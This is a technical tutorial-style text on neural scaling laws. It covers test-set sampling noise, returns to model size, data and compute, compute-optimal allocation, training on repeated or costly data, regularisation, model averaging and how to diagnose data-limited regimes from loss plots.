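A test set is a sample, so measured accuracy varies by chance. With m test examples and a true accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/m). It is 0.22 percentage points for 95 percent accuracy on 10,000 examples and 3.5 points for 50 percent accuracy on 200 questions.

Sampling noise from a finite test set can exceed the accuracy gap between neighbouring settings. If error is proportional to compute to the power −0.1, doubling the compute takes a classifier from 95.0 to 95.3 percent accuracy. The standard error of the difference between the two results, measured on separate test sets of 10,000 examples, is 0.31 points, about the size of the gain. On a log error axis, the noise also looks larger as models improve, because the standard error grows relative to the error rate. It is about 1/23 of the error rate at 95 percent accuracy and 1/10 at 99 percent.

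Testing both settings on the same examples helps measure the difference in their accuracy, because only examples that one setting gets right and the other gets wrong affect it. If 200 of 10,000 examples are like this, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.14 percentage points. Publishing each setting's answers to every test example lets readers make this comparison.

A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Hoiem and colleagues model that variation as the sum of two parts. One part is constant and comes from random initial weights and the randomness of training. The other comes from the choice of training examples and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Small datasets therefore need the most repeated runs, each on a different random subset.

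Hints can also save test compute on benchmarks where a model generates its answers with some randomness. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that one hinted attempt per problem ranked nearly equal models as accurately as five attempts without hints, because hints widen the gaps between models and mostly preserve their order. For ordinary classifiers, the simplest remedy is to rank close settings by loss, which gives a graded score on every example, and to show accuracy with error bars alongside it.

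## Returns to scale when the data can grow

When fresh data are plentiful, extra compute can go into a larger model, more training examples, or both. Each has its own return, measured as a slope on logarithmic axes.

### Three slopes

The return to model size is how steeply the excess loss falls as parameters increase, with the dataset fixed. The return to data is how steeply it falls as the dataset grows, with the model fixed. The return to compute is how steeply it falls along the frontier, where model and dataset grow in the best proportion. A return of 0.2 means that doubling the input cuts the excess loss by 13 percent.

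If every run makes a single pass over its data, the two-panel plot shows the returns to data, model size and compute. Each line in the left panel joins runs of one model size. Because C = 6ND, doubling the data along that line doubles the compute, so the line's slope is the return to data. Each line in the right panel joins runs on one dataset, and its slope is the return to model size. The frontier's slope is the return to compute.

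Under the additive law, the return to model size is α times the size penalty's share of the excess loss, and the return to data is β times the data penalty's share. The table gives both returns for the four language-model settings from the first section, using the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Return to model size | Return to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 0.12 | 0.18 |
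| 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1.45 billion | 69 billion | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last setting is compute-optimal for its budget, and its returns to model size and data are equal, as they are at every point on the frontier. If the return to data were higher, a researcher could get a lower loss for the same compute by training a 1 percent smaller model on 1 percent more data. At the optimum, the return to compute equals them too, because extra compute brings the same gain whether it goes into a larger model or more data.

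### The slope of the frontier

A fixed compute budget ties the two inputs together, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the additive law gives

excess loss = A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and solving for N gives

N* = [αA/(βB)]^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).

The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best dataset size grows as C^(α/(α+β)). At the best model size, the size penalty falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data penalty stays in a fixed proportion to the size penalty, so the excess loss falls at the same rate.

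The frontier exponent, αβ/(α+β), is smaller than both α and β because additional compute must be divided between more parameters and more tokens. With the published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it is 0.154. Halving the size penalty takes 7.7 times the parameters and halving the data penalty takes 11.9 times the tokens, so halving the excess loss takes about 91 times the compute. Doubling the compute lowers the excess loss by only 10 percent.

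### How refits change the constants

Videau and colleagues fitted the additive law to two other sets of language-model runs: another group's Farseer grid, which has 404 settings with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and their own SK-Grid, which has 134 settings. They also refitted the law to only the smallest models and shortest runs in SK-Grid. The last two columns follow from the fitted α and β.

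| Runs used for the fit | α | β | Floor | Frontier exponent | Compute to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 | 0.154 | 91 times |
| Farseer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.127 | about 230 times |
| SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.75 | 0.162 | about 70 times |
| SK-Grid, cheap runs only | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.213 | about 26 times |

The last two rows come from the same models and the same text, but the low-compute runs give a higher floor and a steeper slope. The rows aren't directly comparable, because halving the excess loss lowers the loss by a different amount when the floor is different. A frontier exponent therefore means little without its floor. Even from the same measurements, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.69, while Videau and colleagues got 1.91 when they refitted them.

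### Why curves flatten and cross

The curve for a single model size flattens, and the return to data falls towards zero, because more data can't reduce the penalty for the model's limited size. The table compares a 1-billion-parameter model with the frontier, using the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Compute (C) | Tokens for the 1-billion model | Its loss | Frontier loss | Best model size |
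|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 100 billion | 2.39 | 2.38 | 1.45 billion |
| 6 × 10²¹ | 1 trillion | 2.22 | 2.18 | 4.1 billion |
| 6 × 10²² | 10 trillion | 2.14 | 2.03 | 12 billion |
| 6 × 10²³ | 100 trillion | 2.09 | 1.93 | 33 billion |

The loss curve of the 1-billion-parameter model levels off near 2.04 because the model's size limits what it can gain from more data. At 10 trillion tokens, doubling the data again would cut the excess loss by 4 percent, while doubling the parameters would cut it by 17 percent. The plateau alone therefore doesn't show that scaling has stopped working. Lines that join runs on one dataset flatten because the fixed amount of data limits what larger models can gain.

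With the same constants, the curves for models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters cross at about 3.3 × 10²¹ operations. At that budget, a model with about 3 billion parameters would reach a lower loss than either.

The additive law may be wrong about how the loss curve levels off. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) argue that a fixed network approaches its limiting loss as 1/D, whatever the data, because a finite sample adds random error with a variance proportional to 1/D. In the additive law, the data penalty falls as 1/D^β throughout, with β around 0.3. If Bahri and colleagues are right, the curve levels off more abruptly than the additive law predicts. They expect the result to hold for training in small batches but don't prove it, and their theory describes networks trained to completion, not single-pass runs.

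"Explaining Neural Scaling Laws" finds that error falls more slowly, with an exponent that varies more between datasets, when the data limit a very large network or when the model's size limits training on very large datasets. It explains this by treating the network as dividing a d-dimensional input space into small regions and predicting separately in each one. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many regions, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d. Changing the input images or adding noise to them changed the measured exponents a lot, while merging the classes into broader ones didn't, which suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs. The predicted link between the exponent and d was clear on artificial data but not on standard image datasets.

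The number of training steps can also limit the loss. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) models a task as a long list of patterns, from common to rare, that a network learns roughly in order of frequency. Model size, data and steps each limit how far down the list the network gets, and the tightest limit sets the loss. When that limit is steps, neither a larger model nor more data helps until the network takes more steps. On the plot, runs of different sizes would then end at nearly the same loss, which looks like a floor. Because the theory takes the largest of the three penalties instead of adding them, its curves have sharp corners where the additive law has gradual bends. Both give the same frontier exponents when model size and data are the two active limits.

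### A law in which model size and data interact

Videau and colleagues tested the additive law's assumption that model size and data act independently. They did this without assuming a formula, by estimating from neighbouring runs how the gain from a larger model changes as the data grow. On the Farseer grid, the gain was larger with more data. This is the reason for the fitted power, k, in their law:

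L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the additive law. The fitted value of k is 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on SK-Grid. With the constants fitted to SK-Grid, the coupled law predicts that growing a model from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.03 with 1 billion tokens and by 0.11 with 100 billion, while the additive law predicts 0.09 in both cases. On a plot of raw loss against dataset size, the gap between the curves for two model sizes would widen as the dataset grows under the coupled law and stay constant under the additive one.

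Raising the sum to a power doesn't change which setting has the lowest loss, so the formula for the best split is the same. The ratio of tokens to parameters on the frontier is

D*/N* ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β)).

The two laws have different constants, however, and the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters can rise with compute under one and fall under the other. On Farseer's data, the ratio rises slowly under the additive law, as C^0.03, and falls under the coupled law, as C^−0.11. Two estimates taken directly from the measured losses, without either law, gave exponents of −0.14 and −0.15. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the optimum is about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive law and 20 to 40 under the other estimates. These figures extrapolate to almost 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the main grid.

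The drift would show in how quickly the colours change along the frontier. When compute increases a thousandfold, the best model grows 46-fold and its dataset 22-fold under the coupled law, compared with 29-fold and 35-fold under the additive law.

A falling ratio may not be a general rule. On SK-Grid, the coupled law gives a ratio that rises with compute. On a grid of training runs on computer code and on the measurements of Hoffmann and colleagues, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the coupled law was only about as accurate as the additive one. Videau and colleagues also warn that the choice of learning rates and batch sizes can change the apparent interaction. It is safest to fit both laws to the grid at hand and check whether they imply different settings.

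### Rare features make data the slower input

Model size and data can also have truly different exponents. Sous and Winer (2026) derive this in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* from the rarity of some useful features of the data. In their model, each example can contain many features, and feature j appears with probability 1/j^(a+1), where a sets how quickly features become rare as j increases. A network can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in its training data.

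Only about D^(1/(a+1)) distinct features appear in D examples. If a = 1, this is roughly √D, so seeing twice as many features takes four times the data, whereas representing twice as many takes only twice the parameters. The exponent for data is therefore smaller than the exponent for model size by a factor of a + 1. In the main example, the exponent is 1.15 for data and 2.3 for model size. When a is at or below zero, common features dominate and the two exponents are equal.

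On the plot, curves joining runs of one model size would fall slowly while data are the limit, and curves joining runs on one dataset would fall steeply while model size is the limit. Along the frontier, dataset size would grow faster than model size. If C = 6ND, these exponents would make the best dataset size grow as C^(2/3) and the best model size as C^(1/3), so a thousandfold increase in compute would multiply the examples per parameter by ten. Sous and Winer count the compute needed to train to completion, N × D × min(N, D), which gives exponents of 1/2 for dataset size and 1/4 for model size. Their single-size curves also have a spike where the number of parameters matches the number of features seen, though regularisation or early stopping would smooth it out.

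The theory covers a linear model with a fixed random first layer. Sous and Winer tested a version with a nonlinear activation function. When features were rare, the loss fell with an exponent of about 1.5 as the model grew but only about 1.2 as the data grew. When features were common, an exponent of 1.5 fit both. This supports the mechanism, but the first layer was fixed here too, so it isn't clear how much of the effect remains in networks that learn their own features.

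The additive fits in the table above all have β below α, as this theory predicts. Under the coupled law, however, the Farseer runs have α = 0.32 and β = 0.39, the opposite order. Whether data or model size appears to be the slower input can therefore depend on the formula fitted to the same runs.

### Shifts and changes of slope

The frontier can also show whether a change to the network or its inputs is worth making. A change that shifts the frontier down in parallel on logarithmic axes reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget. If the change makes the frontier steeper, that factor grows with the budget.

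*How to scale your HEP ML models* compares jet classifiers with five sets of inputs. The smallest set contains only the momentum and energy of the particles. The others add, one step at a time, detailed measurements of particle tracks, then electrons, muons and finally combined particle signals from several parts of the detector. Each addition lowered the frontier, and the track measurements helped most. The frontiers of the four richer sets were close to parallel, so better inputs lowered the loss with little change in the return to compute. The smallest set had a different slope, which could be mistaken for a lower return to compute, but the paper attributes it to the loss being close to its floor.

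*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, reports a real change of slope. They trained four types of network to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, using up to 34 million molecules in a single pass. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. The networks differ in how much of this symmetry is built in.

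| Network | Built-in symmetry | Frontier exponent | Compute to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | none | 0.14 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | more detailed geometric quantities | 0.40 | about 6 times |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of MPNN's loss to eSEN's by 1.8. The ordering also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in GPU-hours. They assumed a loss floor of zero, which agreed with their fits but affects every exponent in the table. They took eSEN's settings from earlier work and tuned the other three networks at about 1 million parameters.

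Adding a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule, to teach the MPNN rotational symmetry, made each example take six times as much compute. The frontier moved to the right, and its slope stayed at about 0.14. At that slope, needing six times the compute for the same result corresponds to a loss about 29 percent higher at equal compute. The network learned slightly more from each extra molecule with the penalty, so a plot of loss against dataset size alone would have made the penalty look worthwhile.

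Small changes of slope are hard to detect. Over a hundredfold range of compute, a difference of 0.02 in the exponent changes the ratio of two excess losses by only 10 percent. A frontier that covers a factor of ten or less in compute is rarely enough to tell whether a gain shifts the curve or changes its slope.

### Comparing each method at its own best split

The jet researchers also tested whether learning the four related tasks helps their classifier identify jets. In a model with 6.7 million parameters, each extra task lowered the classification loss for the same number of jets, and all four together lowered it most. Using all four also raised the processing time from 73 to 101 microseconds per jet, so the gain was smaller when loss was plotted against GPU-hours.

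At equal compute, the classifier with all the tasks had a lower classification loss than the classifier without extra tasks across the whole range studied. It also did best with a larger model and less data, so comparing the two at the same model size or dataset size would put at least one at a disadvantage.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A baseline has an excess loss of 10/√N + 10/√D, and a variant has 14/√N + 6/√D. Each row uses the same compute, N × D = 10¹⁰.

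| Parameters (N) | Examples (D) | Baseline excess loss | Variant excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31,600 | 316,000 | 0.074 | 0.089 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 233,000 | 42,900 | 0.069 | 0.058 |

The baseline does better at the smallest size, the two perform equally well at the baseline's best size, and the variant does 16 percent better at its own best size. When each has its best split, the variant's excess loss is 8 percent lower, and the baseline would need 1.4 times the compute to match it. Only this last comparison is between points on the two frontiers. The best splits differed less among the four force-field networks, because the best model size grew roughly as √C for all of them.

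### Diminishing returns and the next range

When the frontier is a straight line on logarithmic axes, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining excess loss. With an exponent of 0.154, an excess loss of 1.0 falls to 0.70, then 0.49, then 0.35. The second tenfold increase takes ten times as much extra compute as the first but lowers the loss by 0.21 instead of 0.30, so each extra operation lowers the loss by about a fourteenth as much on average.

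The slope may also change. The jet researchers warn that fits to small datasets can give biased exponents, even when a power law appears to describe the curves well, because the frontier is steeper before model size starts to matter. Short extrapolations are more reliable. Videau and colleagues grouped the Farseer runs by tokens per parameter. In each group, they fitted a power law with a floor to the runs that used less compute. The fits predicted the losses of the eight runs in each group that used the most compute with an average error of 1 percent.

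Longer extrapolations depend on the choice of law. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the additive and coupled fits to SK-Grid both predict a loss of about 2.64. Lowering that loss to 2.0 along the frontier would take about 2,500 times the compute under the additive law and about 200 times under the coupled law. When Videau and colleagues trained three more models with roughly ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid, the additive law's predictions were off by 5.2 percent on average and the coupled law's by 0.7 percent. A similar test on Farseer hardly separated the two laws, with errors of 2.5 percent for the additive law and 2.3 percent for the coupled law.

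## Returns to scale when the data are fixed

The returns in the previous section assume that the dataset can grow with the budget. If it can't, fresh data run out at a definite amount of compute. For example, at 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens are enough to train a model with 10 million parameters for one pass, which takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Any further compute has to go into more passes over the same tokens, a larger model, or several models whose predictions are averaged.

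### A law with a separate overfitting term

The additive law can't describe this choice. It has no variable for the number of passes, and its loss never rises as the model grows. It also predicts an infinite loss for a tiny dataset, whereas a real network never has to do worse than guessing. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu propose a law without these faults:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

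L is the lowest validation loss that a run has reached so far, E is the floor, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. L₀ does not need to be fitted. For a classifier with K classes, it is ln K, the loss from giving every class the same probability. For the ten digits of MNIST, this is 2.30.

The quantity h measures how far the run falls short, and it has three parts:

- Undercapacity, a/N^α, shrinks as the model grows.
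- Undertraining, b/T^β, shrinks with every example processed, whether new or repeated.
- Overfitting, c × N^γ/U^δ, grows with the model and shrinks with the number of unique examples. It doesn't depend on the length of training.

The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀. When h is 1, the loss is halfway between them. When h is small, the fraction is almost equal to h, so for a single pass with little overfitting the law is close to the additive law.

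With unlimited training on a fixed dataset, undertraining vanishes and the other two terms pull in opposite directions. Setting the derivative of h with respect to N to zero gives the best model size:

N* = [αa × U^δ / (γc)]^(1/(α+γ))

The best model size at first grows with the compute budget, much as it does when training on fresh data. It levels off once a larger model would reach a higher loss however long it trained.

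### Loss against operations on MNIST

Bryant and Liu tested the law on a grid of fully connected networks with two hidden layers. They used ten widths from 16 to 8,192 (13,000 to 74 million parameters) and ten training sets from 10 to 60,000 images, and averaged the results over ten seeds for each setting. The longest runs processed a million images, about 17 passes over the full set.

They plotted the same curves of loss against operations in two rows of panels. In one row, each panel is for one dataset size and has a curve for each model size. The lowest loss falls as the dataset grows, and beyond some network size, larger networks level off at a higher loss than smaller ones. With all 60,000 images, the best network size is about 250,000 parameters, close to the network of width 256. In the other row, each panel is for one model size and has a curve for each dataset size, which shows how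 much a given network gains from more images.

The fitted exponents are δ = 0.58 for images and γ = 0.11 for parameters, so ten times as many images cuts the overfitting term by a factor of 3.8, while ten times as many parameters raises it by only 29 percent. At 60,000 images, the fitted law gives a final loss of about 0.12 at width 256 and about 0.16 at width 8,192.

Bryant and Liu also fitted the law to other grids, and the effect of model size varied widely between them.

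| Runs | Size exponent γ | Data exponent δ | Overfitting term with 10 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.11 | 0.58 | × 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 0.11 | 1.22 | × 1.3 |
| Darcy flow, a fluid simulation | 0.00 | 0.68 | × 1.0 |
| TinyStories, transformer | 0.03 | 0.48 | × 1.1 |
| Published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, transformer | 0.79 | 0.85 | × 6.2 |

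On Darcy flow, the overfitting term doesn't grow with model size, so the law has no best size and each added parameter helps less than the last.

In their fit, Bryant and Liu set U equal to T for any run that hasn't finished its first pass. Such a run has seen only T unique examples, however large the dataset on disk, and the fit would otherwise count data the run never used.

### Predicting runs outside the fit

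Bryant and Liu compared their law with five others on nine grids, four of their own and five from published language-model studies. On each grid, they held out either the 10% of runs with the most compute or the runs with the largest datasets, fitted every law to the remaining runs, and measured the error on the held-out runs. They repeated each fit on 200 resamples of the runs used for fitting.

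The new law had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and in those 16 the best alternative's error was typically 1.5 times as large. On the MNIST runs that used the most compute, the new law's typical error was about 13 percent of the loss, compared with about 30 percent for the best alternative.

The law's error on the TinyStories runs that used the most compute was more than twice that of the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. The law was also slightly less accurate than the simpler additive law on the full MNIST dataset of 60,000 images, where the best model size is 250,000 parameters. Two of its 16 wins are weak evidence, because each test held out four runs from a grid of only 35.

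The accuracy of the fit on the repeated-data grids depends mostly on the overfitting term. Removing it raised the error in log loss on the high-compute MNIST runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Replacing its two exponents with a single power of N/U raised the error to 1.14. The number of examples per parameter was therefore not enough to predict overfitting on MNIST, although a single power did about as well as two on the published language-model grids.

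Bryant and Liu state three limits of the law. It covers validation loss on data like the training data, not performance on other tasks. It is smooth, with a single minimum in model size, so it can't describe a loss that rises and then falls again as the model grows. Its constants depend on the architecture, the parameter-counting method and the training recipe, so each new model family needs its own fit.

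### When examples cost money

The amount of unique data is rarely strictly fixed, because a laboratory can often pay to simulate, label or license more examples. Bryant and Liu therefore include the cost of data in the budget along with the cost of compute. At the best allocation, the last dollar lowers the loss by the same amount whether it pays for parameters, examples or longer training.

The table shows their result for a budget that buys 10²² operations. The first column gives the price of one token as the number of operations the same money would buy.

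| Price of a token | Parameters | Unique tokens | Passes | Loss | Share spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 | 0% |
| 10¹⁰ operations (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 | 12% |
| 10¹² (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 | 63% |
| 10¹³ (expert labels or simulations) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 | 86% |

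As data become more expensive, the best plan uses fewer examples, a smaller model and many more passes over the data. At web-text prices, the loss is the same as it would be if data were free, because nearly three passes over a smaller dataset make up for having fewer tokens.

The direction of the shift is more trustworthy than the figures. Bryant and Liu took the exponents for size and training length from Hoffmann and colleagues, but chose the overfitting constants for illustration. The undertraining term also counts a repeated token as much as a new one, even on the thousandth pass. In the language-model experiments described below, validation loss stopped improving after 21 passes at most, so 1,250 passes is probably far too many for an ordinary language model.

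Already owning the data changes the calculation only by removing their price. Someone who owns a large dataset should use all of it, and should buy more only if another example would lower the loss more than spending its price on compute.

### Larger models with stronger regularisation

In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss can go on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text when compute is unlimited. They began with a standard recipe that used a weight decay of 0.1, and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data for each model size. Going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million.

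They then also tuned weight decay separately at each size. The search started from a reasonable guess, changed one hyperparameter at a time by one notch, moved to any better setting, and stopped when no neighbouring setting was better.

| Parameters | Standard recipe: passes | Tuned recipe: passes | Tuned recipe: weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
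| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, roughly following 3.43 + 0.05/N, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The largest model had seven parameters for every unique token, about 140 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. To test this formula, Kim and colleagues later trained models with 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, and it predicted their losses to within 0.01. Models of the same sizes trained with the standard recipe overfitted.

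The result did not hold when Kim and colleagues applied the smallest model's settings to every size. Using its weight decay everywhere stopped the loss from falling steadily with size, and using its 16 passes over the data everywhere made the curve level off much sooner.

The value 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model on this dataset. More data would lower it, so it isn't the floor of the additive law. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that this limit falls towards a loss near 1.9 as the dataset grows, with the gap shrinking as dataset size to the power of about −0.23. They advise treating these limits as rough estimates, since each comes from fitting three constants to only a few points.

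### Whether a best size exists

Bryant and Liu's law gives a best model size for a fixed dataset, beyond which the loss rises. Kim and colleagues saw the same kind of rise with their standard recipe, but it went away when they tuned the regularisation at every size. These results don't conflict, because the recipes differ. The MNIST networks had no weight decay and the same learning rate at every width. Similarly, Lovelace and colleagues found that stronger weight decay shrinks the penalty for repeating data. Bryant and Liu restrict each fit to one recipe.

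If γ is zero, as on Darcy flow, the law's overfitting term depends only on the dataset, so the loss falls steadily with model size towards a limit that more data would lower. Kim and colleagues found this pattern.

The main disagreement is about very large models. Bryant and Liu designed their law so that an infinitely large model with finite data does no better than guessing, while Kim and colleagues' fit predicts that such a model has the lowest loss of all. For well-tuned recipes the evidence favours Kim and colleagues, at least up to 16 parameters per token, the highest ratio they tested. Bryant and Liu didn't fit their law to those runs, so it's unclear what value of γ it would need.

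Larger models can do better on fixed data even without weight decay. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon trained 18 language models with 11 million to 680 million parameters on 100 million tokens for 40 passes, with no weight decay. The larger models generally reached a lower minimum validation loss, but the gain was small. Assuming a loss floor of 1.25, ten times the parameters cut the loss above that floor by about 5 percent, while ten times the data cut it by about 32 percent.

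A rise at the wide end of a plot therefore reflects the training recipe and the dataset together, so it's worth retuning the largest network with stronger regularisation before concluding that the dataset can't support a larger model.

### A bump in model size and a flat stretch of frontier

Loss may fall, rise, and then fall again as model size grows, a pattern known as double descent. *How to scale your HEP ML models* reports this for jet classifiers trained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 million unique jets. The loss for each model size was the best early-stopped loss over all the numbers of passes tried. The peak was at larger models for larger datasets, and it flattened out beyond about 100 million jets.

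Bryant and Liu saw no double descent in their experiments and suggest that keeping the best loss so far hides it. The jet results show that early stopping doesn't always hide double descent. If a grid ended near the top of the bump, a reader would wrongly conclude that the best model is a small one. The jet researchers kept weight decay fixed and note that it may affect how the loss scales when data repeat. It is not known whether stronger regularisation would remove the bump, as it removed the rise for Kim and colleagues.

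The bump also affects the frontier. As the budget grows, the best use of extra compute changes from more passes to a larger model. Between these two regimes, according to the law that the jet researchers fitted, the frontier for a fixed dataset is almost flat over roughly a factor of ten in compute, after which the loss falls again towards its final plateau. On a plot that covers less than a factor of ten in compute beyond the start of the flat stretch, the stretch could easily be mistaken for the end of improvement. If the effect were stronger, the best model size would stay the same over a range of budgets and then jump.

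The earlier classifier with 86 million parameters, which lies above the single-pass frontier, is an example of compute used on a fixed dataset. By the formula C ≈ 256ND, each pass over its 7.7 billion jets took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Its distance from the frontier measures the extra compute needed because fresh data were short.

### Averaging several models

A researcher can train several models of the same size that differ only in their random seeds, and average their outputs, instead of training one larger model. For language models, this means averaging the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Training K models takes K times the compute of training one.

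Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of K models, each with 300 million parameters and trained on the same 200 million tokens. The loss fell from 3.57 for one model towards 3.34 as K grew, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly as 1/K. Averaging three models gave a lower loss than they estimated for a single model of unlimited size.

Kim and colleagues compared limits rather than compute budgets, but their fitted curves and numbers of passes are enough to plot the results against compute. The losses in the table are approximate, and all but the first come from the fitted curves.

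| Compute | Setting | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | one model, 300 million parameters | 16 | 3.57 |
| 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | one model, 600 million | 8 | 3.51 |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | two averaged models, 300 million each | 16 | 3.46 |
| 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | one model, 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.47 |
| 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | five averaged models, 300 million each | 16 | 3.39 |
| 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | one model, 3.2 billion | 8 | 3.45 |

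At the smallest budget, it is better to use the compute for a larger model than for extra passes over the data. Near 10¹⁹ operations, training a larger model and averaging two models work about equally well, and beyond that averaging is better. Combining the two methods by averaging very many very large models would give an estimated loss of 3.17, which the standard recipe would need about five times the data to match. Without extrapolation, averaging five models of 1.4 billion parameters gave the same improvement as 3.75 times the data.

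The best training settings for a model in an ensemble differ from the best settings for a model used alone. Kim and colleagues found that doubling the passes over the data and halving the weight decay made each model overfit slightly more but lowered the ensemble's limiting loss from 3.34 to 3.27. A plot of ensembles whose members were tuned individually will therefore understate how much averaging can help.

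Yang, Miao and Bordelon found a similar advantage without weight decay. On 100 million tokens, four averaged models of 85 million parameters had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model twice as wide, with four times the parameters. Their fit of loss against dataset size implies that about 45 percent more unique text would give the same gain. Across the other sizes they tested, the advantage over a wider or deeper model ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

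However, they matched the compute of full 40-pass runs and took each loss from the best checkpoint. Averaged models reach their lowest loss later than single ones, and larger models reach it earlier. The fitted trends suggest that the four averaged models reach it after about 13 passes and the wide model after about 6. Up to those checkpoints, the averaged models used roughly twice as much compute, so their advantage at equal compute is probably smaller than 0.16.

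Averaging also increases the compute needed for each prediction, because all K models must run. Kim and colleagues avoided this by distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. They generated text with eight models of 300 million parameters and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the eight models together and 3.57 for the best single model trained directly. The new model's training run processed about 33 billion tokens, ten times as many as an ordinary 16-pass run, and should also be counted in the training compute on the learning curve.

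### Where single-pass scaling breaks down

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* explains these results with a simplified model, a linear predictor that learns from random features of the data. For E averaged predictors, the test error is

shared error + (error of one predictor − shared error)/E.

Predictors trained on the same dataset share some error that comes from that dataset, and averaging them can't reduce it. The rest of their error is variance, which differs from one predictor to another. When the number of parameters equals the number of examples, the variance keeps growing late in training while the shared error stays bounded. Averaging suppresses the variance, so the predictors can train longer before the loss starts to rise.

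In this theory, the rules for fresh data still hold for some time after the first pass through the dataset. At low compute, repetition has little effect, and the best model size grows as it would with fresh data. The rules break down once that size becomes comparable to the number of examples, P. At that size, harmful growth in the error begins after a training time proportional to P^b, and each unit of training time takes compute proportional to P, so the breakdown happens at a compute proportional to P^(b+1). The constant b, which is above 1, describes how quickly the features weaken from the strongest to the weakest. Ten times the data therefore raises the compute at which the rules break down more than a hundredfold.

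The theory assumes noise-free targets and features that don't change during training. Its counts of parameters and examples also don't translate directly to transformers and tokens, so it can't predict the breakdown point for a real dataset.

The measured stopping points only partly agree with the theory. Averaging did delay the best stopping point in the language models, and larger models reached theirs earlier, after 6 passes compared with 21 for the smallest. When the dataset grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens at a fixed model size, the best number of passes fell from 14 to 9. Kim and colleagues and the jet researchers found instead that larger datasets supported more passes.

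The difference may come from the schedule. Yang, Miao and Bordelon took the stopping point from long runs at a constant learning rate, whereas the other two groups planned and tuned runs of each length. With batches of 131,072 tokens, 14 passes over the smallest dataset take about 1,100 steps, while 9 passes over the largest take about 6,900. Models trained on the small datasets may have needed the extra passes to take enough steps.

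### Recognising a data-limited region on a plot

A frontier can be flat for several reasons, and the two-panel plot distinguishes most of them. The table applies only if the number of passes was tuned for each setting.

| What the curves do | Likely limit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One model size levels off, and larger models go lower | Model size | Train a larger model |
| All sizes level off near one loss, and that loss is lower for larger datasets | Unique data | Add data, or average several models |
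| All sizes level off near one loss on every dataset | Floor, or too few steps | Train longer, with smaller batches |
| Larger models level off higher than smaller ones | Recipe, or the bump of double descent | Retune weight decay, then try a much larger model |

When no more data are available, researchers can test for a data limit by training on random halves of the dataset and measuring how much the loss rises. Fits by Yang, Miao and Bordelon imply that, in their runs at 100 million tokens, halving the data would raise the loss by about 0.3 nats, while halving the model would raise it by about 0.04. The returns to data and to model size are equal at a compute-optimal point, but here the return to data is about seven times as large, so the runs are strongly data-limited.

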